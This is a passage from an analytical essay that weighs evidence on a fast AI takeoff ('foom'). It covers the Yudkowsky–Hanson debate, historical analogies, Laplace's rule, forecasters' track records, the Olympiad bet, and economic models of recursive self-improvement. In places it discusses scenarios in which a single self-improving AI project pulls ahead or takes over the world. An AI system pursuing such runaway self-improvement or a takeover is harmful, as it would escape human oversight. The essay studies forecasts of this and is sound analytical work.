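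Yudkowsky admitted that his own method would probably have done no better. He imagined himself admiring the first replicator and perhaps expecting it to spread to the walls of its tidal pool and stop. He thought someone could in principle have used the behaviour of atoms, which did not change when life began, to predict what came next. That may be true, but no forecaster could have done the calculation. The first replicator is therefore a reason to be less confident in trends, but it is not a success for causal reasoning.

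His second case is the human brain. He wrote a dialogue between two observers, Believer and Skeptic, who have seen everything in the universe except intelligence and are wondering what the first talking apes might achieve. Skeptic objects that brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without building anything complicated, that a hand axe is far simpler than a dividing cell, and that returns must diminish at some point. Skeptic also argues that brains have no ribosomes, so they can't make proteins by thinking, and that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with these apes, so they should be about 95% as good at trading ideas. Believer's boldest forecast is that in a billion years brains will be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade, but people managed this within a few thousand years of inventing writing.

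In the dialogue, Skeptic's objections all lead him to the wrong answer, and each has a counterpart in the case against foom. This should trouble anyone who relies on such objections alone to put foom below 1%. But Yudkowsky wrote both parts knowing the outcome, and someone could write a similar dialogue about Engelbart, set in 1968, in which Skeptic would be right. The rise of humans also took at least hundreds of thousands of years, which is fast only by the standards of evolution. Hanson replied that chimpanzees fell behind because useful genes can't easily pass between species, whereas people copy one another's ideas. He thought we could learn little about foom from the comparison unless something would stop one AI's discoveries from reaching other AIs.

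### Who gained from farming and industry

Farming and industry are mixed cases. Farmers grew more food, which fed more people, who could clear more land and breed better crops. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen's steam engine pumped water out of an English coal mine, so miners could dig more of the coal that such engines burned. The plain feedback argument would have predicted an explosion in both cases, and growth did eventually speed up enormously. But according to Hanson's 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum, the change took a few millennia for farming and a few centuries for industry. Both were far too slow to count as a fast takeoff.

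Nor did one group end up with everything. In *History of Transition Inequality*, a blog post from the same year, Hanson compared the gains of those who moved first. A few thousand people at most, in each of several population bottlenecks, seem to have been the ancestors of everyone now alive. In Europe, Africa and Bali, invading farmers contributed only about 20–50% of the later population, because the locals learned to farm quickly enough to survive. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's people in 1500 and has about 4% now. Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of the people alive today descend from Western Europeans of 1500, and concluded that starting the industrial revolution had multiplied their share by less than 2.5. (A rise from 18% to 50% is a factor of about 2.8, so his limit is slightly too low.)

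Counting descendants leaves out income and power. Hanson acknowledged that Western Europe had gained more in income, and a commenter objected that the inequality that matters is in power. By the early twentieth century, European empires ruled much of the world, so the industrial revolution may have looked quite like a local takeoff to someone in a colony. But several rival countries shared the lead. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson noted that Britain, where industry began, did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe.

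He offered three reasons why first movers had gained less each time. The economy now doubles in fewer generations, so families that gain an advantage have less time to outbreed the rest before others catch up. People have become better at sharing information, and larger parts of the world depend on one another. He concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". He admitted that his first reason was sensitive to changes in generation length, and it seems to fail for AI, because a program can copy itself far faster than people can raise a child. The other two reasons don't depend on reproduction speed, but they assume that an AI project is as open and as reliant on its neighbours as an eighteenth-century country was.

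### Denials that failed

Forecasters have also been wrong in the other direction, by denying that a technology was coming. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and Yudkowsky, in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" (2017), use the same well-known examples. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech and soon afterwards, by some accounts the next morning, conceived of a nuclear chain reaction. In 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and three years later he produced one. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903.

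Ord and Yudkowsky reasonably concluded that an expert's confident denial does little to rule out a surprise. However, a critic who checked their examples found them weaker than they look. Rutherford's remark provoked the discovery that refuted it, and he may have been playing down a dangerous idea on purpose, as Ord acknowledges in a footnote. When a colleague asked Fermi what he meant by "remote", he said 10%, so he may have been well calibrated. The evidence for Wright's remark is his own recollection in 1908. The critic also thought that Ord and Yudkowsky had probably picked cases that suited their point, which would make them a poor guide to how often experts are wrong.

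The critic's readers made some good replies. If a denial can bring about its own refutation, forecasting is even harder than Ord and Yudkowsky suggested. If experts say "remote" when they mean 10%, they will badly mislead the public even if they are well calibrated. One reader pointed out that hand-picked cases can still show the minimum frequency of surprises. If nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are among the hundred most important technologies, then at least 2% of them took almost everyone by surprise. That seems right, and 2% is higher than Hanson's figure for foom, though being surprised by a new technology is much more common than being overpowered by one.

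The nuclear case is also the best example of causal reasoning correctly predicting an explosion. Szilard saw that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would sustain a chain reaction. In 1933 he did not know which element might do this, and for years his candidates failed. At the end of 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium splits, and within months physicists had measured how many neutrons it releases. Yudkowsky had found it hard to name a past case in which a causal argument clashed with the conventional forecast, but this is one, and the causal argument was right.

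The argument was conditional, however. Szilard could be very confident that such an element would explode, but he had no good grounds for thinking that one existed until the 1939 measurement. Nobody has yet found a comparable measurement for a self-improving AI.

### Sorting the cases

The table's top row lists cases where feedback gave a reason to expect an explosion, and the bottom row lists cases where trends or expert opinion gave a reason to expect none.

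| | Explosion | No explosion |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback suggested one** | Szilard's chain reaction | Engelbart's tools; Eurisko; the computer industry; Good's and Moravec's dates |
| **Trends or experts suggested none** | First replicator; human brains; farming and industry (faster growth, but no single winner) | Most other inventions |

The bottom-right cell is by far the largest, but it is easy to forget because people rarely write about ordinary inventions that didn't take over the world. Hanson lists fire, writing and plastics among the famous inventions that left the basic growth rate unchanged.

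The two rows test different methods, so a fair comparison requires applying the plain feedback argument to the bottom row too. Replicators make replicators, and food feeds farmers, so the argument would have predicted an explosion in both cases. But it would also have predicted one from writing, which helps people record better ways to teach writing, and from fire, which helps people make better tools for gathering firewood. It would have caught every real explosion, but it would also have raised a false alarm for almost every useful invention. Trend-following is right nearly all the time, but it fails in the few cases that changed the world most.

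To judge how confident to be about the next case, a forecaster needs to know what proportion of alarms turn out to be real, and neither fault shows this.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating such proportions from a short record. After *s* successes in *n* comparable cases, the probability that the next one succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The rule assumes that, before seeing any cases, the forecaster considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely.

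Suppose someone lists ten past occasions when feedback seemed about to cause an explosion, and finds that it did so once. Laplace's rule gives a probability of (1 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 17%. This is far below high confidence in foom, but about seventeen times Hanson's upper limit.

The figure depends heavily on which cases are listed. The next table starts with two cases and adds others in turn. The first replicator and the human brain count as successes because a single lineage took over in each case.

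| Cases on the list | Successes | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| Engelbart and Eurisko | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| Plus optimising compilers and the computer industry | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Plus the first replicator and human brains | 2 of 6 | 38% |
| Plus farming and industry, as successes | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| Plus farming and industry, as failures | 2 of 8 | 30% |
| The previous list plus 100 ordinary inventions, as failures | 2 of 108 | 3% |

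The answers run from 3% to 50%, and every list is defensible. Farming and industry count as successes if success means faster growth, but not if it means a single winner. For foom it should mean a single winner, which favours the lower figure. Whether to include ordinary inventions depends on how strong a feedback loop must be to count as an alarm. Anyone who includes a hundred of them is testing the plain feedback argument, with all its false alarms. Someone testing the threshold argument would leave most of them out, but would then have to explain how a forecaster could have known at the time that their loops were weak.

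The rule is also biased, because it gives 50% when there are no cases. This is why two failures in two cases leave a higher estimate than one success in ten. An estimate of 50% is a strange starting point for a claim as unusual as foom. A forecaster who started at 1%, and gave that estimate the weight of ten cases, would move to 5.5% after seeing one success in ten.

Even with this generous starting point, extreme probabilities are hard to reach. Laplace's rule gives 90% only after eight successes with no failures, and less than 1% only after 99 failures with no successes. Nobody has a list like either of these unless they include every ordinary invention and exclude the human brain. So history makes it difficult to justify high confidence in foom, or to justify Hanson's figure without the further reasons he gives.

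### Who chose the cases?

Each side picked its examples after learning how they turned out. Hanson chose Engelbart, an inventor whose team failed, and Yudkowsky chose the two greatest breaks in the history of life. People remember Engelbart because his ideas were later widely adopted. Dozens of forgotten teams may have tried to build self-improving tools and made much less progress, so there have probably been more false alarms than any list includes.

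The first replicator and the human brain have the opposite problem. No one would exist to list cases if either event hadn't occurred, so both were certain to be listed as successes, however unlikely they were beforehand. Yudkowsky noted that replicators must form very rarely, because otherwise life would be common around other stars. If so, there may be billions of tidal pools on other planets where nothing happened, and a fair list would count them as failures. But a forecaster beside a pool where a replicator had already formed would need a list of only the pools with replicators, and we don't know how often those led to anything like life on Earth.

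A list fixed in advance avoids much of this. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) examines one by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, two of the best-known futurists of their day. In 1967 they published a list of a hundred innovations they considered very likely by 2000, and wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight technical experts to grade the forecasts, and about 45% proved accurate. Kahn and Wiener were right about widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, but wrong about human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

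Muehlhauser was inclined to think they really had expected 90–95% of the list to come true. They gave a separate list of "less likely" innovations odds of between one to five and five to one, or about 17% to 83%, so they must have put the main list above 83%. On that reading, they were hugely overconfident. He added that many of the forecasts were vague, and that nobody in 1967 had asked other experts how likely each one was.

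The list can't supply a base rate for intelligence explosions, because it concerns whether inventions arrive, not how fast they improve. But it shows how far "very likely" can be from the truth when informed people forecast technology decades ahead. Kahn and Wiener also had an advantage over anyone forecasting foom, which would be a single event without precedent. They forecast a hundred separate things, most of which resembled existing technologies.

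### "No earlier tool did its own research"

The natural reply is that these comparisons fail because Engelbart's mouse, the steam engine and farming could not do research. People did the research each time, at the speed people think, and an AI that can do research would remove that limit. Yudkowsky said the only past event he would compare with the arrival of such an AI was the dawn of life, and even then only for its size.

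Hanson had predicted this kind of answer. He warned that people usually justify ignoring the record by explaining why the current case is exceptional, as they had with the dot-com companies, and he advised keeping "a wary open mind". His warning is sensible, but it can't settle the matter, because a few cases really are exceptional. The first replicator and the human brain both were, and an observer who applied his warning to them would have failed to see it.

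The reply can justify high confidence only if the difference it describes explains why the earlier loops failed. If Yudkowsky's explanation is correct, the difference explains Engelbart's failure well, since an AI that did its own research would be working on the part that Engelbart's tools left to people. If Hanson's is correct, it explains the failure less well. A tool that needs thousands of small improvements from a large community of users would still need them, and a project that kept its AI secret would have to find them on its own.

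The reply also needs a definition of research that doesn't change after each failure. Eurisko devised new rules, tried them and kept the ones that worked, which is a simple kind of research. If defenders of the reply say that this didn't count because it lacked insight, they should explain how to recognise insight in a future program before knowing whether that program took off. Otherwise, they could excuse the next disappointment in the same way, and no outcome could count against the argument.

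Even a good definition can only rule out past cases as comparisons. If no past case is comparable, then *s* and *n* are both zero, and Laplace's rule gives its starting value of 50%, which is only an assumption. So showing that the past failures don't apply doesn't show that foom is likely. High confidence would have to come from evidence about AI doing research. For example, someone could state beforehand how much faster progress should become when software does a tenth of the research, then a half, and check the forecast each time. A run of correct forecasts would be much better evidence about speed than any analogy with steam engines, but it wouldn't show whether one project would keep the gains.

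Until then, a forecaster has to allow for the chance that the reply is wrong. Suppose she is 60% sure that research by AI makes the old cases irrelevant. If they are irrelevant, she is 95% sure of foom, and if not, she accepts the 17% from one success in ten. Her overall credence should be 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.17, or about 64%. If she is 90% sure that the old cases are irrelevant, her credence rises to 87%. She can reach high confidence this way only if she is nearly certain both that AI research breaks with the past and that foom would follow.

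## The forecasters' own records

Nobody can yet measure how far AI research breaks with the past, so anyone who is nearly certain about it is relying on their own judgment. We can partly check that judgment against their earlier predictions. A poor record is a reason to trust a forecaster's stated confidence less, though it doesn't make their argument wrong.

### Garfinkel's list

By 2022 Yudkowsky was writing as if AI were virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried that newcomers to the subject were accepting his estimate on trust. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022), he argued that they should give it no more weight than the estimate of any other smart person who had thought about AI risk for a long time. He supported this with a list of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions.

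In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people were virtually certain to misuse it, and he hoped superintelligent AI would come first. Garfinkel understood this fear to be a large part of the reason for founding the institute where Yudkowsky still works. In 2001 Yudkowsky apparently believed the institute's small team could build such an AI itself, and that it would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also sponsored a new programming language, Flare, which it expected to solve problems that no other language realistically could.

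The list also includes the 2008 scenario of a brain in a box in a basement. Garfinkel thought the following decade had counted against it, because AI had advanced by using enormous amounts of computing power and data. In the debate, Yudkowsky had allowed that growth of twenty orders of magnitude in a week might be possible once an AI had nanotechnology, and Garfinkel thought even ten would be an extreme prediction. He found Yudkowsky's reasons too weak for forecasts like these. One was that a person's genome takes up less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel accepted that a fairly short program might therefore match a person, but pointed out that computing power could still be the main obstacle to building one.

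Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said a fuller survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He acknowledged it might be unfair to bring up what Yudkowsky wrote at about age twenty. But he thought the nanotechnology forecast was informative because it closely resembled Yudkowsky's later one about AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky thought a new technology was much more likely to cause imminent doom than most people did. Garfinkel had not fully read every text he summarised, and he put the chance that he would eventually want to correct something at around 50%.

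### How much the misses count

A critic replied that half of the examples were more than fifteen years old and that Yudkowsky had publicly disowned his views from that period. The 2001 forecast included the words "only a guess", and the critic thought it looked more like a 70% interval than a 90% one. Yudkowsky and the critic both still held the later views on the list, so calling them errors assumed what Garfinkel needed to prove.

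Another commenter answered that disowning a forecast doesn't remove it from a person's record. That is true, but noticing a mistake is some evidence of having learned from it. In an imagined dialogue, Yudkowsky had described his teenage self as "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", and said that at that age he hadn't yet learned to put probability distributions on his forecasts. He has also declined to turn his intuitions about dates into probabilities, fearing that the numbers would be worse. That may be sensible, but it leaves later readers with less to check.

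A list of misses that a critic has picked out deserves much less weight than a list fixed in advance. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes twenty independent predictions with 90% confidence in each, there is a 61% chance that she will miss at least two. An overconfident forecaster whose 90% predictions come true only 60% of the time will almost certainly miss at least two. So a critic who searches all twenty and reports two misses has raised the odds that the forecaster is overconfident by a factor of only about 1.6. If the critic had named two predictions before knowing the results and both had failed, the factor would be 16 (0.4² divided by 0.1²). Garfinkel's evidence probably falls between these cases. He chose known misses, but he also looked for dramatic forecasts about technology, and Yudkowsky can't have made very many of those.

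Some readers objected to the exercise. One thought it unhealthy to challenge a person's credibility instead of engaging with their arguments, and Yudkowsky had published his at length. Others replied that nobody has time to check every argument that matters. Someone with no training in chemistry and ten hours to spend on nanotechnology may do better to use most of that time finding out whom to trust.

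The objection is right that Yudkowsky's 1999 predictions don't make the argument for foom any stronger or weaker. But the argument doesn't determine a probability by itself. Yudkowsky has to judge how strongly its causal reasoning supports his conclusion, and his earlier judgments of that kind are relevant to how much to trust this one.

In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Richard Ngo objected that the method favours people who never say anything new. He wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground, and he considered Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on the subject. He agreed there was a good case that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but wanted to correct for this and still give his view substantial weight. In his example, Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research and everyone else is 10% sure. Halving Yudkowsky's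 figure and weighting it at 30% gives 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. Applied to foom, this method would rule out high confidence but could still double a sceptic's estimate.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that exact credences matter for decisions. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction matters in only one possible future in 10,000, but if the probability is below 50%, prevention matters in more than half of them.

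Garfinkel disputed only that Yudkowsky's probabilities deserve unusual weight, which he considered a separate question from whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative. He also said that his own post was less useful overall than Christiano's, which went through Christiano's agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky.

### Scoring the 2008 debate

A fairer test would cover both debaters and avoid picking their worst moments. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) attempts this by scoring the predictions in the book of their debate that had strong evidence for or against them after fifteen years. The book also includes their 2011 in-person debate and some later summaries. A prediction counts in favour of the man whose followers would have been less surprised by what happened.

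| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer to events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, Lenat's hand-built store of knowledge | Would not work | Promising | Yudkowsky |
| Software copies of human brains | AI would probably come first | Copies slightly more likely to come first | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Passing learned knowledge between AIs | Hard | Easier as designs became standard | Hanson |
| Passing better methods between AI projects | Hard | Easier as designs became standard | Hanson |
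| Computing power | Much less important than algorithms | Very important | Hanson |
| Existing human knowledge | A good design could skip much of it | Essential | Unclear |
| General learning systems | A few deep insights | Many small improvements | Depends on the reading |

The computing result is the most damaging to Yudkowsky. He had roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Modern AI began to advance quickly in 2012, when researchers trained a neural network on graphics chips, which let them make it much larger. The computing power that developers used then doubled about every six months until 2020. Hanson had written that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously. Yudkowsky later attributed the reliance on computing power to the limitations of human researchers,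 not to a basic fact about computer science. That might be right, but it doesn't make his forecast any better, since human researchers were always going to build these systems.

Yudkowsky has claimed that general learning systems support his view over Hanson's. He says Hanson thought AIs would need separate training in many fields, whereas GPT-3, a language model from 2020, turned out to be simpler and more general than even Yudkowsky had argued. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* found no clear prediction of such a system in the book of their debate. Yudkowsky had said that an AI would need a general mind to do a job such as biology research, but he had not said that a simple design would produce one.

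Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that reached superhuman skill at Go without studying any human games. Hanson thought this was very weak evidence, because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly without human knowledge. Language models, which are much less narrow, learn from a large share of everything people have written. Yudkowsky seems to have been closer to the truth about how broad AI's abilities would be, and Hanson about how much human knowledge AI would need to acquire them.

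Commenters on the post disputed several of its verdicts. One would have given Yudkowsky the point about passing on learned knowledge, because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch. Another replied that researchers can merge some networks by averaging their internal settings, but this usually requires networks that began training from the same starting point. A commenter suggested that researchers in 2008 would have got further with today's algorithms than with today's chips. Others thought Hanson should get no credit for predicting the importance of data, because his praise for Cyc showed he had expected AI to need a lot of custom engineering for each skill.

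Scoring a prediction can't teach readers much if they still disagree, fifteen years later, about what it meant. Hanson also leads by three to two on the five clear questions, the smallest margin possible. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes only that Hanson probably did a little better.

But the questions aren't all equally relevant to foom. Cyc and brain copies concern which kind of AI will arrive first. Computing power and sharing bear on whether a small team could pull ahead of everyone else, and all three points on those topics went to Hanson. This is a good reason to be less confident in the basement version of foom. The debaters' disagreement about what happens once an AI can redesign itself remains untested, so the score doesn't cover it.

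### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which school-age mathematicians attempt six very hard problems over two days. In November 2021 Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal by 2024 at about 1%. He then looked at past papers and found that solving four problems had been enough for gold more often than he remembered. His final estimate was 8% for a gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the public site Metaculus gave a similar probability, and Yudkowsky gave "at least 16%".

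*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano 2022) sets out what Christiano and Yudkowsky would each learn from the result. Christiano had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%, and said that a bronze or silver medal wouldn't change his mind. The two had also looked for something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that both would be taking a risk, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled before the world was about to change completely.

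In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level at the International Math Olympiad. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes one of the company's researchers, who said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. It solved every problem except the sixth, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule. Christiano had clarified that the AI had to exist before the contest, in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the result.

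Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a 16% probability, twice Christiano's 8%, so the result is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92 divided by 0.84). But both men expected that no AI would win.

Christiano first wrote that someone who had given the two men equal weight should now give Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 would be more sensible, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano moved his claim to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

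An observer who gives equal weight to both men, and takes their credences in foom to be 90% and 15%, would have a credence of 52.5%. If the Olympiad result led her to multiply the relative weight of the more confident man by 2, her credence would rise to 65%. A factor of 1.05 would raise it only to about 53%. The smaller change seems closer to right, because the bet was about one mathematics contest and the men's disagreement about foom comes mostly from other beliefs.

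Christiano said in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard (fast) takeoff from 30% to 50%. Together with his 8% for a gold medal, this implies that he thought a gold about 13% likely if takeoff would be hard and about 6% likely if not. He reasoned that an early gold would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI progress more than the slow, smooth growth of computing power does. But he also said that the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in proving theorems by computer. In his view, such neglected fields are where jumps should happen.

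The result was more informative than he expected in one respect. According to the researcher Willison quotes, OpenAI did not use a method built narrowly for this task, so the surprise was partly about the speed of general AI research, where companies were spending heavily. It was still a surprise about when an ability would arrive, which a steep but continuous trend could have produced.

### Forecasters who expected too little

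Many other forecasters also gave an Olympiad gold very low odds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were experts in the relevant fields, and others were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the 38 of the 172 questions that now have answers. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what AI achieved.

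| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about one in 500. They aren't independent, because unexpectedly fast progress would make all four more likely, so it is fairer to treat them as one large surprise than as four. Still, the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%.

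These forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Their underestimate therefore looks specific to AI, which weakens the case for dismissing foom because most forecasters expect gradual change.

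It is harder to say how far this raises the probability of foom. If AI reaches a given score sooner than forecasters expect, human-level AI may also arrive sooner than they expect. That doesn't show how long the next stage will last or whether one project will pull ahead. Good and Moravec made the opposite mistake, predicting human-level AI too early, and that didn't settle those questions either.

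In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have more impact than the panel had expected nine months earlier. One upward revision is what good forecasters should make after surprising news, but a long run of them would suggest a persistent bias, because a forecaster who can predict that she will raise her estimate next year should raise it now.

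The panel still disagrees a good deal. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports low median forecasts for AI's performance on hard programming problems, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of one set of these problems by 2030.

### From many small questions to one large one

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, including the risk from AI. If accuracy on small questions carried over to large ones, the most accurate forecasters might share a view of the long-term future. Only 38 questions had known answers, so the study could have missed a weak link. More answers will come in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists.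 Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

A good short-run record can also come from always predicting no change, a habit that would fail in the year a takeoff began. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

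Records are more useful for judging how extreme a forecast should be. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure of foom, but only 60% of her earlier 95% claims about new technology came true. If her record carried over completely, we should read her 95% as 60%. If there is a 50% chance that it carries over, and her 95% is right if it doesn't, we should read it as about 78%.

The same correction applies to very low estimates. Hanson's 1% may be right if his account of growth is right. But if a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the account is wrong, and would give foom 15% in that case, her overall credence should be 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 3.8%. Three of those 3.8 percentage points come from the chance that Hanson's account is wrong. Careful people can give very low odds to something that happens within three years, as the superforecasters did with their 2.3% for the Olympiad.

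We would need a long record to justify taking either extreme at face value. To be fairly sure that a forecaster's "95%" doesn't really mean 80%, we would need to see about fourteen such independent predictions in a row come true, since 0.8¹⁴ is about 4%. To be equally sure that "1%" doesn't really mean 3%, we would need about a hundred such predictions with none of the events happening. The five clear questions from the 2008 debate and one bet on an Olympiad are far too few for either test.

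## Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Forecasters' records are too short to justify extreme confidence, so measuring the feedback loop itself would be a better test. In 2008 Yudkowsky could only point to Fermi's k, because nobody knew how to estimate an equivalent for AI. Researchers now have a rough equivalent, based on a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. They use it to ask whether a software intelligence explosion is possible, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating without any growth in computing hardware or human labour.

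### Two exponents

The model has one main equation:

dA/dt = θ·E^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software, which researchers usually measure by how little computing power it needs to reach a given result. E is the amount of research labour, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ sets how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers' percentage rate of improvement falls by about 30% each time the software's quality doubles.

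With a fixed number of researchers, then, growth slows down. But if AI does the research, better software is as good as more researchers, since halving the computing power that each AI researcher needs lets a company run twice as many. E is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = c·A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c·A^(λ−β), which rises as the software improves only if λ is greater than β. If they are equal, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, the rate falls toward zero. I. J. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it might not, even if AI did all the research, because ideas might get harder to find so quickly that growth wouldn't accelerate.

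Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.072, so the next doubling takes 0.933 times as long. Infinitely many doublings still fit into a finite time, as they do in Yudkowsky's model of engineers who run on their own chips (dy/dt = e^y). But in his model each doubling takes half as long as the last. With these values, all the doublings together take 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15 times as long as the first. If the first takes four months, the whole explosion takes about five years.

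For much of that time, it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth. The table shows how long software takes to become about a thousand times better (ten doublings) if the first doubling takes four months.

| λ − β | Time for ten doublings | Pace afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15 months | 16 times as fast |
| 0.1 | 30 months | twice as fast |
| 0 | 40 months | the same |
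| −0.1 | 56 months | half as fast |

In the model, the second row is an explosion and the fourth is a fizzle, but the times they take to reach a thousandfold improvement differ by only about two years. With λ − β at 0.1, the software would have to become ten billion times better before progress was ten times as fast, and it may reach its limits long before that.

### How fast the loop starts

The five-year figure assumes that the first doubling takes four months, which is close to some estimates of today's pace. Automating research could make the starting pace much faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many AI researchers one company could run in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and AI systems use roughly 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work.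 That is enough for the equivalent of about 20 million human researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for error. The calculation assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

If a company went overnight from a thousand researchers to a million equally good ones, and λ were 0.6, progress would be about 63 times as fast. A doubling that would have taken four months would take about two days, and the whole infinite series of doublings would take about a month. The same two exponents can therefore give a takeoff of five years or a few weeks, depending on how suddenly the workforce grows.

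An overnight change is unlikely because AI is taking over research gradually, so some of the speed-up should come before the last task is automated. The equation also assumes that each improvement feeds back into research immediately. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading AI system can take three months or more. A one-month takeoff would require a much faster way to improve systems, such as repeatedly adjusting one that has already been trained.

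Ord's point doesn't rule out enormous acceleration. He gives the example dA/dt = A·log(A), which eventually outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed delay in the loop has a similar effect. In the long run, the number of doublings grows by a factor of λ/β with each round. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and rounds of three months, the number of doublings per year would roughly double every year.

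### What the estimates show

Researchers usually combine the exponents into one number, r = λ/β, and r must be above 1 for an explosion. Over a period of steady growth, r is how many times software quality doubles each time research effort doubles. If software doubled in quality every year and research effort doubled every eighteen months, r would be 1.5.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method in 2025, comparing doubling times in several areas of AI with the growth in research effort. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured labour by the number of people who had published papers in each area. Davidson and Tom Houlden studied computer vision, and Ege Erdil and colleagues studied computer chess. Tadepalli (2026) collected these estimates and added a new one in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

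| Estimate | Area | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | none | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

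Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges include values on both sides of it.

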